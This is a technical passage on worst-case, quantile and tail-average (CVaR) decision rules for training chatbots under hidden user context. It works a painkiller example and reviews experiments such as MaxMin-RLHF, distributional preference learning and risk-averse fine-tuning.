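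The set can also contain utility functions. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent for the worst utility function within a chosen distance of the estimated one. A distance of zero gives ordinary training. In the painkiller example, if the harms in dangerous contexts could be up to a quarter larger than estimated, Direct's lowest mean is 4.9 and Cautious's is 5.61, so the agent picks Cautious. Their experiments test whether training settles on a solution, but don't measure how much the caution lowers average performance.

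### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the group version of the rule to language models. Their method assumes that the designer knows which rater made each comparison but not which group the rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models and sorts the raters by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives that rater's comparisons the highest probability.
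2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its own raters.

The second stage begins when the groups stop changing. At each step, the algorithm estimates the language model's average reward in every group, finds the lowest, and updates the language model to raise it, with the usual KL penalty. If another group then has the lowest average, the next update raises that group's reward instead. Anonymous, pooled comparisons are not enough for this method, and the designer must also choose the number of groups.

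In a first test, 80 percent of the simulated preferences favoured film reviews with positive sentiment, and 20 percent favoured short ones. The small language model GPT-2 produced positive but long text when trained on a single reward, and text that was both positive and short when trained with MaxMin-RLHF.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different written preferences. The accuracy columns below show how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices on one dataset. The win rates, from another dataset called P3, show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

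| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 55.85% | 52.62% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 55.56% | 48.89% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 58.06% | 46.67% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 56.00% | 45.00% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.78% | 55.56% |

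At a ratio of 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. That would be expected if the groups often want opposite things and the model has learned what the majority wants. The win rates are weaker evidence because the test had only 50 prompts, which gives each rate a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but the difference was in the same direction on the two other datasets. On one, the minority's win rate was 60.00 percent with MaxMin-RLHF and 48.00 percent with a single reward at 6:1. On the other, the rates were 56.00 and 49.40 percent.

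The majority lost almost nothing on P3, where its win rate was 57.78 percent instead of 58.06, probably because one reply could often please both groups. The painkiller example has no such reply, since the best answer for healthy users is the worst for those with liver disease. The raters were also easier to sort than real people are likely to be. The algorithm looked for two groups, there were exactly two, and they were the same size in the sorting test. It placed every rater correctly after four rounds, but we can't infer from this that it would find a minority of one in eleven.

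### The price of protecting a small region

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares an average-focused policy with a robust one in a short lemma. The lemma divides contexts into an easy region and a hard region that has probability ε. In the table, δ > 0 and y ≤ x.

| Policy | Utility in the easy region | Utility in the hard region |
|---|---|---|
| Average-focused | x + δ | y − δ |
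| Robust | x | y |

The robust policy's worst case is better by δ. Its mean is lower by

(1 − ε)·δ − ε·δ = (1 − 2ε)·δ

so an agent that maximizes the mean picks the other policy whenever ε is below one half.

Lee and colleagues use the lemma to show that training on an average can neglect a small hard region. With the same numbers, the robust policy that protects this region lowers mean utility by 0.98δ when ε = 1 percent, because 99 of every 100 users lose δ so that one can gain δ. This is a poor trade unless that one user is already much worse off than the rest.

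The lemma assumes that both policies exist and that the gain and the loss per user are equal. In the painkiller example, the trade-off varies greatly between steps. Moving from Direct to Cautious improves the worst case by 380 and lowers mean utility by 0.24. Moving from Cautious to Decline improves the worst case by only 20 more and lowers mean utility by another 5.66, which is almost all of the worst-case rule's total loss in mean utility.

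Lee and colleagues propose MAESTRO for users who want different balances between objectives. The user's weights appear in the prompt, for example 80 percent harmless and 20 percent helpful, and a single model has to serve every combination. During training, an adversary shifts the sampling towards the combinations on which the model currently scores lowest. A limit keeps the adversary from concentrating entirely on one combination. Without it, the model would train only on the worst-served combination, and the training target would change abruptly whenever a different one became the worst served. As the designer loosens this limit, the objective approaches the pure minimum, much as the painkiller scores do when ε rises.

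The table compares MAESTRO with the best of four other methods on each measure. The scores come from reward models and are averaged over five training runs.

| Pair of objectives | Worst-served weights: MAESTRO | Best other method | Average over weights: MAESTRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | 0.760 | 0.407 | 1.320 | 1.124 |
| Humorous and helpful | 1.084 | 0.665 | 1.505 | 1.232 |
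| Good summary and faithful | −0.282 | −0.184 | 0.604 | 0.670 |

On the first two pairs, MAESTRO improved both the worst case and the average. On summarization it led on neither measure. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of conflict between the two summarization objectives, which left the adversary little to exploit. The methods differ in many ways besides the adversary, so a more direct test replaced the adversary with three fixed ways of sampling the weights. None of the three worked well on both the harmless–helpful and humorous–helpful pairs, and MAESTRO matched or beat all of them.

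These results are consistent with the lemma's trade-off. MAESTRO's model takes the weights as input, so it can give different replies to users who want different things, and extra training on difficult weights need not make replies worse for other users. When the context is hidden, the model treats every user who sends the same prompt the same way, so improving the reply for some can make it worse for others.

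### Objections to the worst case

A worst-case agent ignores how often each context occurs, even when its designer knows the frequencies well. Harsanyi shows how absurd this can look with a traveller who turns down a good job because the flight might crash. Frequencies are often the least reliable numbers in the problem, as they are in the choice between Direct and Cautious, and this is an argument for the worst-case rule. But an agent can allow for that by using a range of frequencies, and with any range whose upper limit is a few percent, it chooses Cautious instead of refusing.

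Ignoring frequencies also doesn't protect the agent against missing data. A sample of 100 raters has a 37 percent chance of missing the dangerous context. If it does, the agent picks Direct, which then has the best worst case. Otherwise the agent picks Decline, so it never picks Cautious. Collecting more ratings makes a refusal more likely, because a new rating can lower an option's minimum but can't raise it.

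One extreme context can also veto an option. A user with liver disease has a strong complaint against Direct, and many people would accept a veto there. But the rule gives the same veto to one user in a million who would be 1 point worse off. With real ratings, one careless or dishonest rater can block a harmless reply. If every option has received the lowest possible score from someone, the rule ranks them all equally. Taking the minimum over group averages reduces the effect of a bad rating, but it can also miss severe harm to one person, because one rating barely changes the average of a thousand.

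The worst-case choice also depends on which contexts or distributions the designer lists. Wald called the class of possible distributions "a datum of the decision problem", so the statistician must have it before applying the rule. Dividing users by age instead of health, or adding a one-in-a-million context, can change which option has the highest minimum. Mean utility is much less sensitive to the list. The new division leaves the overall average unchanged, and the rare context seldom matters to it unless the stakes there are enormous.

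Maxmin expected utility has a similar problem, because a small change to the boundary of its set of distributions can change its choice. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that the rule treats all distributions in the set equally and excludes all others. Raising the designer's upper limit on the probability of dangerous contexts from 1 percent to 1.1 percent changes the choice from Direct to Cautious. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a wider family of rules that penalize less plausible distributions. Maxmin expected utility is the extreme case, with no penalty inside the set and an infinite penalty outside it.

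*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* describes another alternative, which gives each distribution a probability of being correct. It applies a concave function to an option's mean utility under each distribution, then averages the results using those probabilities. Suppose the designer thinks there is a two-thirds chance that dangerous contexts make up 0.5 percent of cases and a one-third chance that they make up 2 percent. Direct's mean utility is 7.95 at the lower frequency and 1.8 at the higher one, while Cautious's is 5.79 and 5.40. If the concave function is the square root, averaging and then squaring the result gives 5.41 for Direct and 5.66 for Cautious. Cautious wins because its mean depends less on which frequency is right.

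The remaining objection is that the worst-case rule requires comparing levels of utility between people, and comparisons of replies don't reveal those levels. Suppose two groups in MaxMin-RLHF have average rewards of 2 and 3. Subtracting 2 from all of the second group's rewards changes none of the predicted choices, but the second group now counts as the worst off. The rule does need less information than averaging in one respect. Applying the same increasing function to all utilities leaves the order of the minimum scores unchanged, so the designer doesn't have to know whether −400 is twenty times as bad as −20.

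Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences within a context, so an added constant cancels. It still depends on units, since doubling one group's utilities doubles its regrets. Lee and colleagues faced the same difficulty with objectives whose rewards had different ranges. They gave the adversary each reward's smoothed rank within its batch but still trained the model on the rewards themselves. Rescaling each reward by its known range worked about as well.

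A designer could measure each group's utility relative to a refusal, so that a refusal always scores 0. The agent would then answer only when at least one reply was better for every group than a refusal.

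## What do quantile and tail-average rules choose?

Two rules from finance focus on bad outcomes, as the worst-case rule does, but also account for how common those outcomes are. The quantile rule scores an option by a fixed low percentile of its utility distribution over contexts. The tail-average rule scores it by the average utility over the worst fraction α of that distribution, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The designer has to choose a level for either rule (the percentile or α), and in the painkiller example the level matters as much as the rule.

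### The quantile rule

For a level q,

quantile score of a = smallest x such that u(a, z) ≤ x in at least a share q of contexts

An option's score is the utility at which the total probability, added up from the worst utility to the best, reaches q. When q is 5 percent, Direct's −400 contributes only 1 percent, so the total reaches 5 percent among the contexts worth 10, and Direct scores 10. Cautious's −20 also contributes 1 percent, and the total reaches 5 percent among the contexts worth 4, so Cautious scores 4. Decline scores 0. The agent picks Direct because the probability of harm is below q and so doesn't affect the score.

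At a level of 1 percent, the total reaches q at each option's worst utility, so the scores are −400 for Direct, −20 for Cautious and 0 for Decline, and the agent picks Decline. If the designer raises the level to 1.1 percent, Direct's score jumps to 10 and the agent switches to Direct, the most dangerous reply. The agent never picks Cautious, because Direct has the highest score at every level above 1 percent.

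A small error in the frequencies has the same effect. If liver disease affected 0.9 percent of users instead of 1 percent, Direct would score 10 at the 1 percent level. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call such jumps "distressing" in a measure that governs enormous sums of money. They also object that the quantile does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. For example, Direct would still score 10 at the 5 percent level if its harm were −400,000.

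The quantile does guarantee that at least 95 percent of users get the 5 percent score or better. That may be enough when the remaining outcomes can't be much worse, but in the painkiller example they can be.

### The tail average

The worst 5 percent of outcomes for Direct come from the 1 percent of users in dangerous contexts and another 4 percent who get 10. The tail average is therefore (1 × (−400) + 4 × 10) / 5 = −72. For Cautious it is (1 × (−20) + 4 × 4) / 5 = −0.8. Decline scores 0, so the agent refuses to answer.

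At α = 10 percent, the tail includes another 5 percent of users. Direct scores (−400 + 90) / 10 = −31. For Cautious, the additional users come from ordinary contexts, where it is worth 6, so it scores (−20 + 16 + 5 × 6) / 10 = 2.6 and the agent now picks it.

The second calculation for Cautious uses only 5 of the 95 percentage points of ordinary contexts. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this "splitting the atom", which matters whenever many contexts share the same utility. The common shortcut of averaging all outcomes at or below the quantile works for smooth distributions, but at the 10 percent level every outcome of Direct and Cautious is at or below the quantile. The shortcut would therefore return their means, 5.9 and 5.66, so the agent would pick Direct.

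Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, point out that the tail average equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α falls to 0. With a limited number of contexts it reaches the minimum sooner, here at 1 percent:

| α | Direct | Cautious | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −400 | −20 | 0 | Decline |
| 5% | −72 | −0.8 | 0 | Decline |
| 10% | −31 | 2.6 | 0 | Cautious |
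| 50% | 1.8 | 5.32 | 0 | Cautious |
| 100% | 5.9 | 5.66 | 0 | Direct |

The agent picks Cautious for any α between about 5.7 and 94 percent. Near either boundary, a small change in α can still reverse its choice, but only between options with almost equal scores. Moving from 5.6 to 5.7 percent raises Cautious's score from −0.07 to 0.04, just enough to overtake Decline. The switch is between close scores because the tail average is also the average of the quantile scores at all levels up to α, as *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) sets out. Raising α slightly therefore changes this average only a little, whereas the quantile rule replaces one value with another.

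The tail average also depends on the size and frequency of a harm. At α = 10 percent, the agent prefers Direct to Cautious until the harm in dangerous contexts exceeds 64, compared with 424 for an agent that maximizes the mean. If only one user in a billion had liver disease, that user would lower Cautious's score by less than a millionth of a point.

### A formula with a movable threshold

Sorting outcomes is awkward when an agent is learning from samples. Rockafellar and Uryasev's work provides another formula, written here for utilities:

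tail average of a = maximum over η of [ η − (1/α) · average over z of max(η − u(a, z), 0) ]

The formula takes a threshold η and subtracts a penalty, which is 1/α times the average shortfall below η. Raising η by a small amount increases the penalty by F/α times that amount, where F is the share of contexts with utility below η. The increases in η and the penalty are equal when F = α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile.

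For Cautious at 10 percent, a threshold of 6 gives 6 − 10 × (0.01 × 26 + 0.04 × 2) = 2.6, the score in the table. A threshold of 4 gives 1.6, and a threshold of 10 gives −33.4.

If the threshold η were fixed, the agent would maximize the mean of a concave function of utility, like the earlier function that doubled negative scores. The tail average differs because each option has its own best threshold, 10 for Direct and 6 for Cautious.

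*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to train chatbots. A neural network, trained together with the language model, predicts η from the prompt and α. The model receives α as an input because the team doubts that one level suits both medical advice and creative writing. Their tail covers the replies the model might give to a prompt, not the hidden contexts.

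### An adversary with limited power

The tail average is also a form of maxmin expected utility. If an adversary can change the contexts' probabilities but can't multiply any of them by more than 1/α, the lowest mean utility it can force is the tail average.

At α = 10 percent, the limit is a factor of ten. Against Cautious, the adversary raises dangerous contexts from 1 to 10 percent and sensitive ones from 4 to 40 percent, which leaves 50 percent for ordinary contexts. The mean is then 0.1 × (−20) + 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.6. The adversary's best strategy is always to multiply the probability of each context by 1/α, starting with the worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the worst fraction α of the original distribution.

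A designer can therefore choose α by asking how far the estimated frequencies could be wrong. If any context might be up to ten times as common as estimated, the appropriate α is 10 percent. The adversary can change the frequencies more freely here than in the earlier calculation, which capped dangerous contexts at 10 percent and kept the other two kinds in proportion. Cautious scored 3.33 under that cap because sensitive contexts could not also become more common.

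Buchak's risk-weighted utility includes both rules as special cases. Her risk function r(P) gives the weight on getting at least a given utility when the probability of doing so is P. For the tail average, r stays at 0 until P reaches 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. For the quantile rule, r jumps from 0 to 1 just above P = 1 − q. Anyone who accepts a separate attitude to risk can therefore accept either rule, and needs some other reason to choose between them.

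### Coherence

Finance offers one such reason. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for measures of risk and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. For scores based on utilities, where higher is better, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if a is at least as good as b in every context, a's score is at least as high.
- Translation: adding the same constant to an option's utility in every context adds that constant to its score.
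- Scaling: multiplying all of an option's utilities by the same positive number multiplies its score by that number.
- Superadditivity: if doing both a and b gives the sum of their utilities in each context, the score for doing both is at least the sum of their separate scores.

Finance researchers state the last property for losses and call it subadditivity. The idea is that combining two investments shouldn't create extra risk. Embrechts and Wang describe it as the key difference between the tail average, which has it, and the quantile, which has only the other three properties.

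Suppose an agent can take two extra actions for each user. Each action has a utility of 1 for 96 percent of users and −100 for the other 4 percent, and the two actions harm different users. At the 5 percent level, each action has a quantile score of 1. If the agent takes both, 8 percent of users get −99 and the rest get 2, so the quantile score is −99. This violates superadditivity, which requires a score of at least 1 + 1 = 2.

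An agent that applies the quantile rule to one action at a time would approve both. It would also approve 25 such actions, each harming a different 4 percent of users, leaving every user with a total utility of −100 + 24 = −76. Maximizing the mean would have prevented this, because each action has a mean utility of −3.04.

The tail average of each action is −79.8, and the tail average of the pair is −99, well above the sum of −159.6. Superadditivity always holds because the adversary has to choose one set of frequencies for both actions when the agent combines them. When the actions are scored separately, the adversary can choose the worst frequencies for each, so the sum of their scores can't be higher than the score of the pair. This argument works for any set of distributions. Conversely, every coherent measure is the worst-case mean over some set of distributions, and the 2020 paper *Quantification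 of Risk in Classical Models of Finance* uses this existing result to define its risk measures.

It is less clear how often the quantile violates subadditivity in practice. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, used theory and simulations to argue that the quantile is subadditive in most practical applications in finance, and they see no reason to adopt a more complicated measure for that property alone. Their conclusion offers little reassurance when a severe harm is concentrated in a context slightly rarer than the designer's level, as in the examples here.

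### Sensitivity to false extremes

The quantile has an advantage when ratings contain errors. Suppose one rating of Decline in a thousand is −10,000 because of a typing mistake, and the others are all 0. The mean falls to −10 and the 5 percent tail average to −200, but the 5 percent quantile stays at 0. The tail average divides by α, here 0.05, so the mistake changes it 20 times as much as it changes the mean.

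Shapiro and Li prove that this weakness also affects other coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, provided that the underlying probability can be divided as finely as one likes. Any share of false data, however small, can move the score by any amount if the false values are extreme enough. They suggest considering measures such as the quantile when robustness to false data matters.

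A rule that ignores a false −10,000 also ignores Direct's real −400 if the two are equally rare. Choosing the quantile to guard against typing mistakes would therefore discard the information the designer wanted a cautious rule to use. It is safer to check extreme ratings against other evidence before averaging them, although the tail average also needs enough data from the tail to be reliable.

### When later choices undo the plan

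The tail average has a further problem when an agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose the chatbot first asks about the user's health. Ninety percent of users, all from ordinary contexts, report no symptoms. The other 10 percent report a symptom. This group consists of everyone in dangerous and sensitive contexts, plus users in ordinary contexts who make up 5 percent of all users.

Direct is clearly best for users without symptoms, who all get 10 from it. The table shows the 10 percent tail average for each reply to the remaining users, first as part of a plan for everyone and then after a user has reported a symptom:

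| Reply to users with a symptom | Score of the whole plan | Score after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −31 | −400 |
| Cautious | 2.6 | −20 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The agent plans to give Cautious to users with a symptom, but refuses when such a user appears. Before the conversation, users with a symptom are the worst tenth of all users, so the tail average is their mean utility. Once the agent learns that a user has a symptom, it averages over only the worst tenth of that group, and everyone in that tenth has liver disease.

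Asking the question can therefore lower the agent's score on its own original measure, even though asking raises mean utility from 5.66 to 9. Asking and then refusing to help users with a symptom scores 0, while giving Cautious to everyone without asking scores 2.6. An agent that foresaw its later refusal would prefer not to ask.

Gagne and Dayan show the same reversal in a two-step decision tree. At the start, one plan has a 10 percent tail average of 0.7 and another has 0. If the agent reaches the second step, the rest of the first plan scores −2 and the rest of the other still scores 0.

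One remedy is for the agent to commit to its original plan by changing α as it learns more, an adjustment that *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) also describes. In the chatbot example, users with a symptom make up all of the original tail, so α rises from 10 to 100 percent when the agent meets one. The agent then ranks replies by their mean within that group and picks Cautious. This seems reasonable for a designer who sets one policy for a whole population, but it makes the agent less risk-averse after bad news.

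The other remedy is to nest the measure:

nested score = tail average, over what the first step reveals, of (tail average over the contexts that remain)

The agent starts with the last choice and works backwards. Among users with a symptom, Decline has the best tail average, so the agent plans from the start to decline and keeps to that plan. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) reports a theorem by Ruszczyński that time-consistent ways of evaluating future risk take this nested form.

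Nesting makes the agent consistent by making it more cautious. Two nested tail averages at 10 percent can concentrate on the worst 1 percent of outcomes, and five can concentrate on the worst one in 100,000. Gagne and Dayan extend their decision tree with a possible loss of 5, which has a probability of one in 10,000 as seen from the start. A nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid it.

They also compare the approaches in a simulated grid. The agent gains 3 by leaving on the right, loses 2 by leaving on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. It sometimes slips downwards, twice as often when moving right. With α = 18 percent, the committed agent heads right from every position, even on the bottom row. An agent that reapplies the tail average at each step also starts by heading right, but turns back after slipping. The nested agent gives up at the start.

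The nested score also depends on when information arrives. *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) notes that it need not depend only on the overall distribution of outcomes. Giving Cautious to every user scores 2.6 if the chatbot asks no question, but −20 if it asks first and ignores the answer, even though every user gets the same reply in both cases. Changing the level wouldn't remove the conflict. Shapiro and Li recall that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, only the mean and the worst case equal their own nested versions.

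*Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) shows that even a nested tail average can permit an inconsistent plan, because improvements outside the tail don't change it. In the chatbot example, the agent could choose Cautious instead of Direct for users who report no symptoms and refuse everyone else. The nested score would still be 0, the best available, although Direct is better once a user reports no symptoms. The designer can rule out such plans by requiring the best choice at every step, including steps that don't affect the initial score.

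## What have experiments with lower-tail objectives found?

In the painkiller example, every rule uses the true distribution of utilities. In practice, a designer has to estimate that distribution, and the estimate is usually least reliable in the tail, where data are scarce and comparisons don't show how bad a harm is. Only experiments can show whether cautious rules still help when they rely on such estimates. Researchers have more often applied these rules to the varying quality of a chatbot's replies than to hidden context, so many of their results apply only partly here.

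### Two objectives in one reward model

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the quantile rule on data with hidden context. They built reward models on the language model Llama-2-7B and trained them on the HH-RLHF comparisons. GPT-3.5 had first relabelled half of the comparisons to hide whether each label recorded helpfulness or harmlessness. It agreed with the original rater 63 percent of the time when both used the same objective, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agree with its raters.

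The test used 187 pairs of replies, each with a safe and a harmful reply to the same prompt. The team counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the reply human raters had chosen. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Training labels | Score used | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
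|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance DPL, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance DPL, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical DPL, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical DPL, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Fitting a distribution didn't by itself make the scores safer. Ranked by their means, the two DPL models favoured the harmful reply in 57 and 60 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so these increases could be chance. The improvement came from ranking the pairs by the 1st percentile of the same fitted distributions, which reduced the counts from 57 to 38 and from 60 to 25.

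The comparison with the standard model is less clear. The categorical model's 25 failures are well below the standard model's 47, but the mean-and-variance model's 38 may not be meaningfully lower. Both percentile scores were also about 2 points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider the accuracies similar, but the standard model was only 18 points better than guessing, so the loss is about a tenth of that margin.

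The percentile rule does not measure harm directly. It favours safe replies only if the model gives harmful ones a wider distribution. In one example pair, the mean-and-variance model gave the harmful reply a higher mean but also a larger standard deviation, so the safe reply ranked higher at the 1st percentile. Refusals also score differently on the two objectives, because they are harmless but unhelpful. If a model gave refusals the wider distribution, the rule would favour harmful replies instead. The results suggest that this was uncommon in the 187 pairs, but it could be common in other data.

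The experiment also doesn't test rare contexts like the danger in the painkiller example. Each of the two objectives supplied half the labels, so with an exact distribution, any percentile up to the 50th would give the utility under the worse objective. This is the same value the worst-case rule would use.

The experiment also doesn't show which cautious rule is best. On a bell curve, the 1st percentile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, and the average of the worst 1 percent is the mean minus 2.67 standard deviations. Both rules subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, so the mean-and-variance results support them about equally.

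The most important limitation is that the team didn't train a chatbot on these scores. They expected that a chatbot would produce harmful replies if its reward model favoured them, which is plausible. But reinforcement learning searches through far more replies than the 187 pairs contain, and it exploits errors in the scores. If the reward model overestimates the 1st percentile of some unusual reply, training will make that reply more common.

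### Training a chatbot on fitted percentiles

Dorka took this further step in 2024, using the reward model that predicts 19 percentiles. Dorka transformed each percentile r into −exp(−λr) and averaged the results to get one reward. The function is steeper at low values, so a low percentile lowers the reward more than an equally high one raises it, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. Suppose λ is 1, one reply scores 0.5 at every percentile, and another scores 0 at half of them and 1 at the rest. The first reply's reward is −0.61 and the second's is −0.68, although both have a mean score of 0.5.

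According to Dorka, the chatbot trained this way performed well and gave fewer extremely negative responses than one trained on the mean. This is some evidence that a cautious score can still work when a chatbot is trained to maximize it. It doesn't test the quantile rule, though, because the reward depends on all 19 percentiles. The reward model's limits also apply here. Its spread partly reflects differences in quality that the features miss, and because it has no percentile below the 5th, the chatbot would still learn to give Direct.

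### Drivers with different preferences

A 2026 study of ridesharing by Hudson and colleagues comes closer to hidden context, because its tail covers differences between people. The team learned a distribution of simulated drivers' route preferences and used it to assign drivers to riders. For each possible assignment, they simulated the routes drivers might choose and calculated the total cost. They picked the assignment whose worst 5 percent of simulations had the lowest average cost.

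They judged the result by "post-decision surprise", the squared difference between the planner's predicted expected cost and the true expected cost. The cautious planner's surprise was 2.4 to 114 times smaller than that of a planner who knew the drivers' average preferences exactly and minimized cost without caution. It was also 1.6 to 25 times smaller than with other ways of learning a distribution for the same cautious rule.

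These large improvements in prediction may have little to do with the tail average. Suppose half of drivers score route A as 2 and the other half score it as 10, where lower is better, while everyone scores route B as 5. Route A's average score is 6, so a planner who knows only average preferences expects everyone to take B, but half will take A. If A takes 12 minutes and B takes 8, the planner predicts an average of 8 minutes, while the true average is 10. A planner who simulated both kinds of driver would predict 10 with or without a cautious rule.

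Hudson and colleagues don't report whether the cautious assignments had higher average costs, but their study does show how a cautious rule can go wrong when the fitted distribution is poor. With the competing methods, drivers seldom arrived later than predicted but often arrived early, a sign of excessive caution. Roads with high costs in this simulation also tended to have highly variable costs, but the team suggests that the competing methods learned to predict one or the other for each road. These methods also performed worse with more training data, which the team says needs further study.

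The tail here is also taken over total cost. In each simulation, the planner draws preferences separately for every driver and adds up all the costs, so one rider's short wait can offset another's long one. This protects a company against a day of high total cost, but not the rider whose driver takes the slowest route. A designer worried about users with liver disease would need to take the tail over individual users.

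### Training on the worst prompts and replies

Most work on language models computes the lower tail over the model's outputs. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) changed one step of RLHF. At each update, the model replies to a batch of prompts and a reward model scores the replies. Ordinary RLHF trains the model on the whole batch, while their method eventually trains it only on the lowest-scoring fraction α.

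The method narrows the batch gradually. If training used only the worst replies from the start, the model would rarely encounter a good answer to a difficult prompt. Training therefore started with a model already fine-tuned on good examples, used full batches for a set number of updates, and then steadily dropped the highest-scoring samples until only the fraction α remained.

In one task the model completed film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. In two others it continued online text and earned reward for avoiding toxicity. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts in the test data, such as the openings of very negative reviews. Higher scores are better.

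| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Training on the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Training on the tail did better in every row. The GPT-2 figures average three training runs. The toxicity results varied little between runs, but the film-review scores had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The GPT-J figures come from one run. Both models are old and small, with 117 million parameters in GPT-2 and 6 billion in GPT-J.

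Pooling the batch makes the tail depend heavily on which prompts are hard. Suppose replies to an easy prompt score 8 or 10 and replies to a hard one score 0 or 2, each with equal chance. The worst half of the pooled replies are all to the hard prompt and average 1. Taking the worst half for each prompt separately gives scores of 8 and 0, which average 4. The pooled version trains the model on hard prompts, while the separate version also discourages its worst replies to easy ones.

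Liu and colleagues used the separate version in September 2026 for risk-conditioned fine-tuning, which trains one model to follow different levels of α. They trained the model at levels from 10 to 90 percent and tested it at levels in between. On three tasks, its tail averages were close to those of models trained separately for each test level. Training took about 8 percent longer than for a single model with a fixed α. The main results use Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, but the team also ran experiments with larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

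A second language model rated the safety of replies from 0 to 10, as a check on the main scores, which came from the same kind of automatic reward that training had optimized. The separately trained models won between 49 and 56 percent of comparisons with the adjustable one, so the two approaches were about equally good by this measure. Both are cautious methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much either improves on ordinary RLHF.

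Another approach sets targets for particular percentiles instead of training on everything below a threshold. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a designer specify the improvement wanted at any percentile of the reward distribution, for one reward or several, and adjusts the reward used in RLHF to enforce it. The paper reports much better quality in the targeted tails, with overall performance maintained, in experiments on conversation and code generation. The percentiles again describe the model's outputs, not differences between users.

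If the reward is mean utility, none of these three methods would steer a chatbot away from Direct. A designer would first have to replace the reward with a pessimistic score, such as a low percentile of the utility distribution that DPL fits over hidden context.

### What happened to average reward

Chaudhary and colleagues found that their method beat ordinary RLHF on the full set of test prompts, not just the worst ones. This is unexpected because a policy that maximizes average reward has, by definition, at least as high an average as any other, so a policy trained on the tail can at best tie with it. When the researchers lowered α from 40 to 20 percent with the rest of the schedule fixed, the reward on 5,000 test samples rose from 1.57 to 1.76.

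One explanation is that ordinary RLHF hadn't reached its best policy, and that training on difficult prompts sped up learning. Another is that the two methods balanced reward against the KL penalty differently. During training, the cautious model received more reward before the penalty but had a lower average return once it was subtracted. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the lower return to the loss of high-scoring samples from each batch, but the same pattern would appear if the cautious model had moved further from its starting point.

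The team measured fluency by perplexity, and the results give some support to the second explanation. Perplexity measures how improbable a fixed sample of real text is under a model, so lower is better. On positive film reviews, it was 47.4 for the cautious GPT-2 and 44.3 for the ordinary one, and it rose from 46.3 to 48.6 as α fell from 40 to 20 percent. The cautious model may therefore have gained some of its reward by getting worse at ordinary language modelling. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same distance from the starting model.

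Liu and colleagues' results show the tradeoff more directly, because they retrained Chaudhary and colleagues' method at several fixed levels and tested each model at other levels. The columns below give average scores over the worst 20 and 80 percent of replies. Harm scores are the negative of a learned cost and toxicity scores are the negative of a probability, so higher is better for both.

| Training | Harm: worst 20% | Harm: worst 80% | Toxicity: worst 20% | Toxicity: worst 80% | Sentiment: worst 20% | Sentiment: worst 80% |
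|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | −0.460 | −0.400 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | −0.105 | −0.086 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | −0.174 | −0.083 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | −0.292 | −0.094 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

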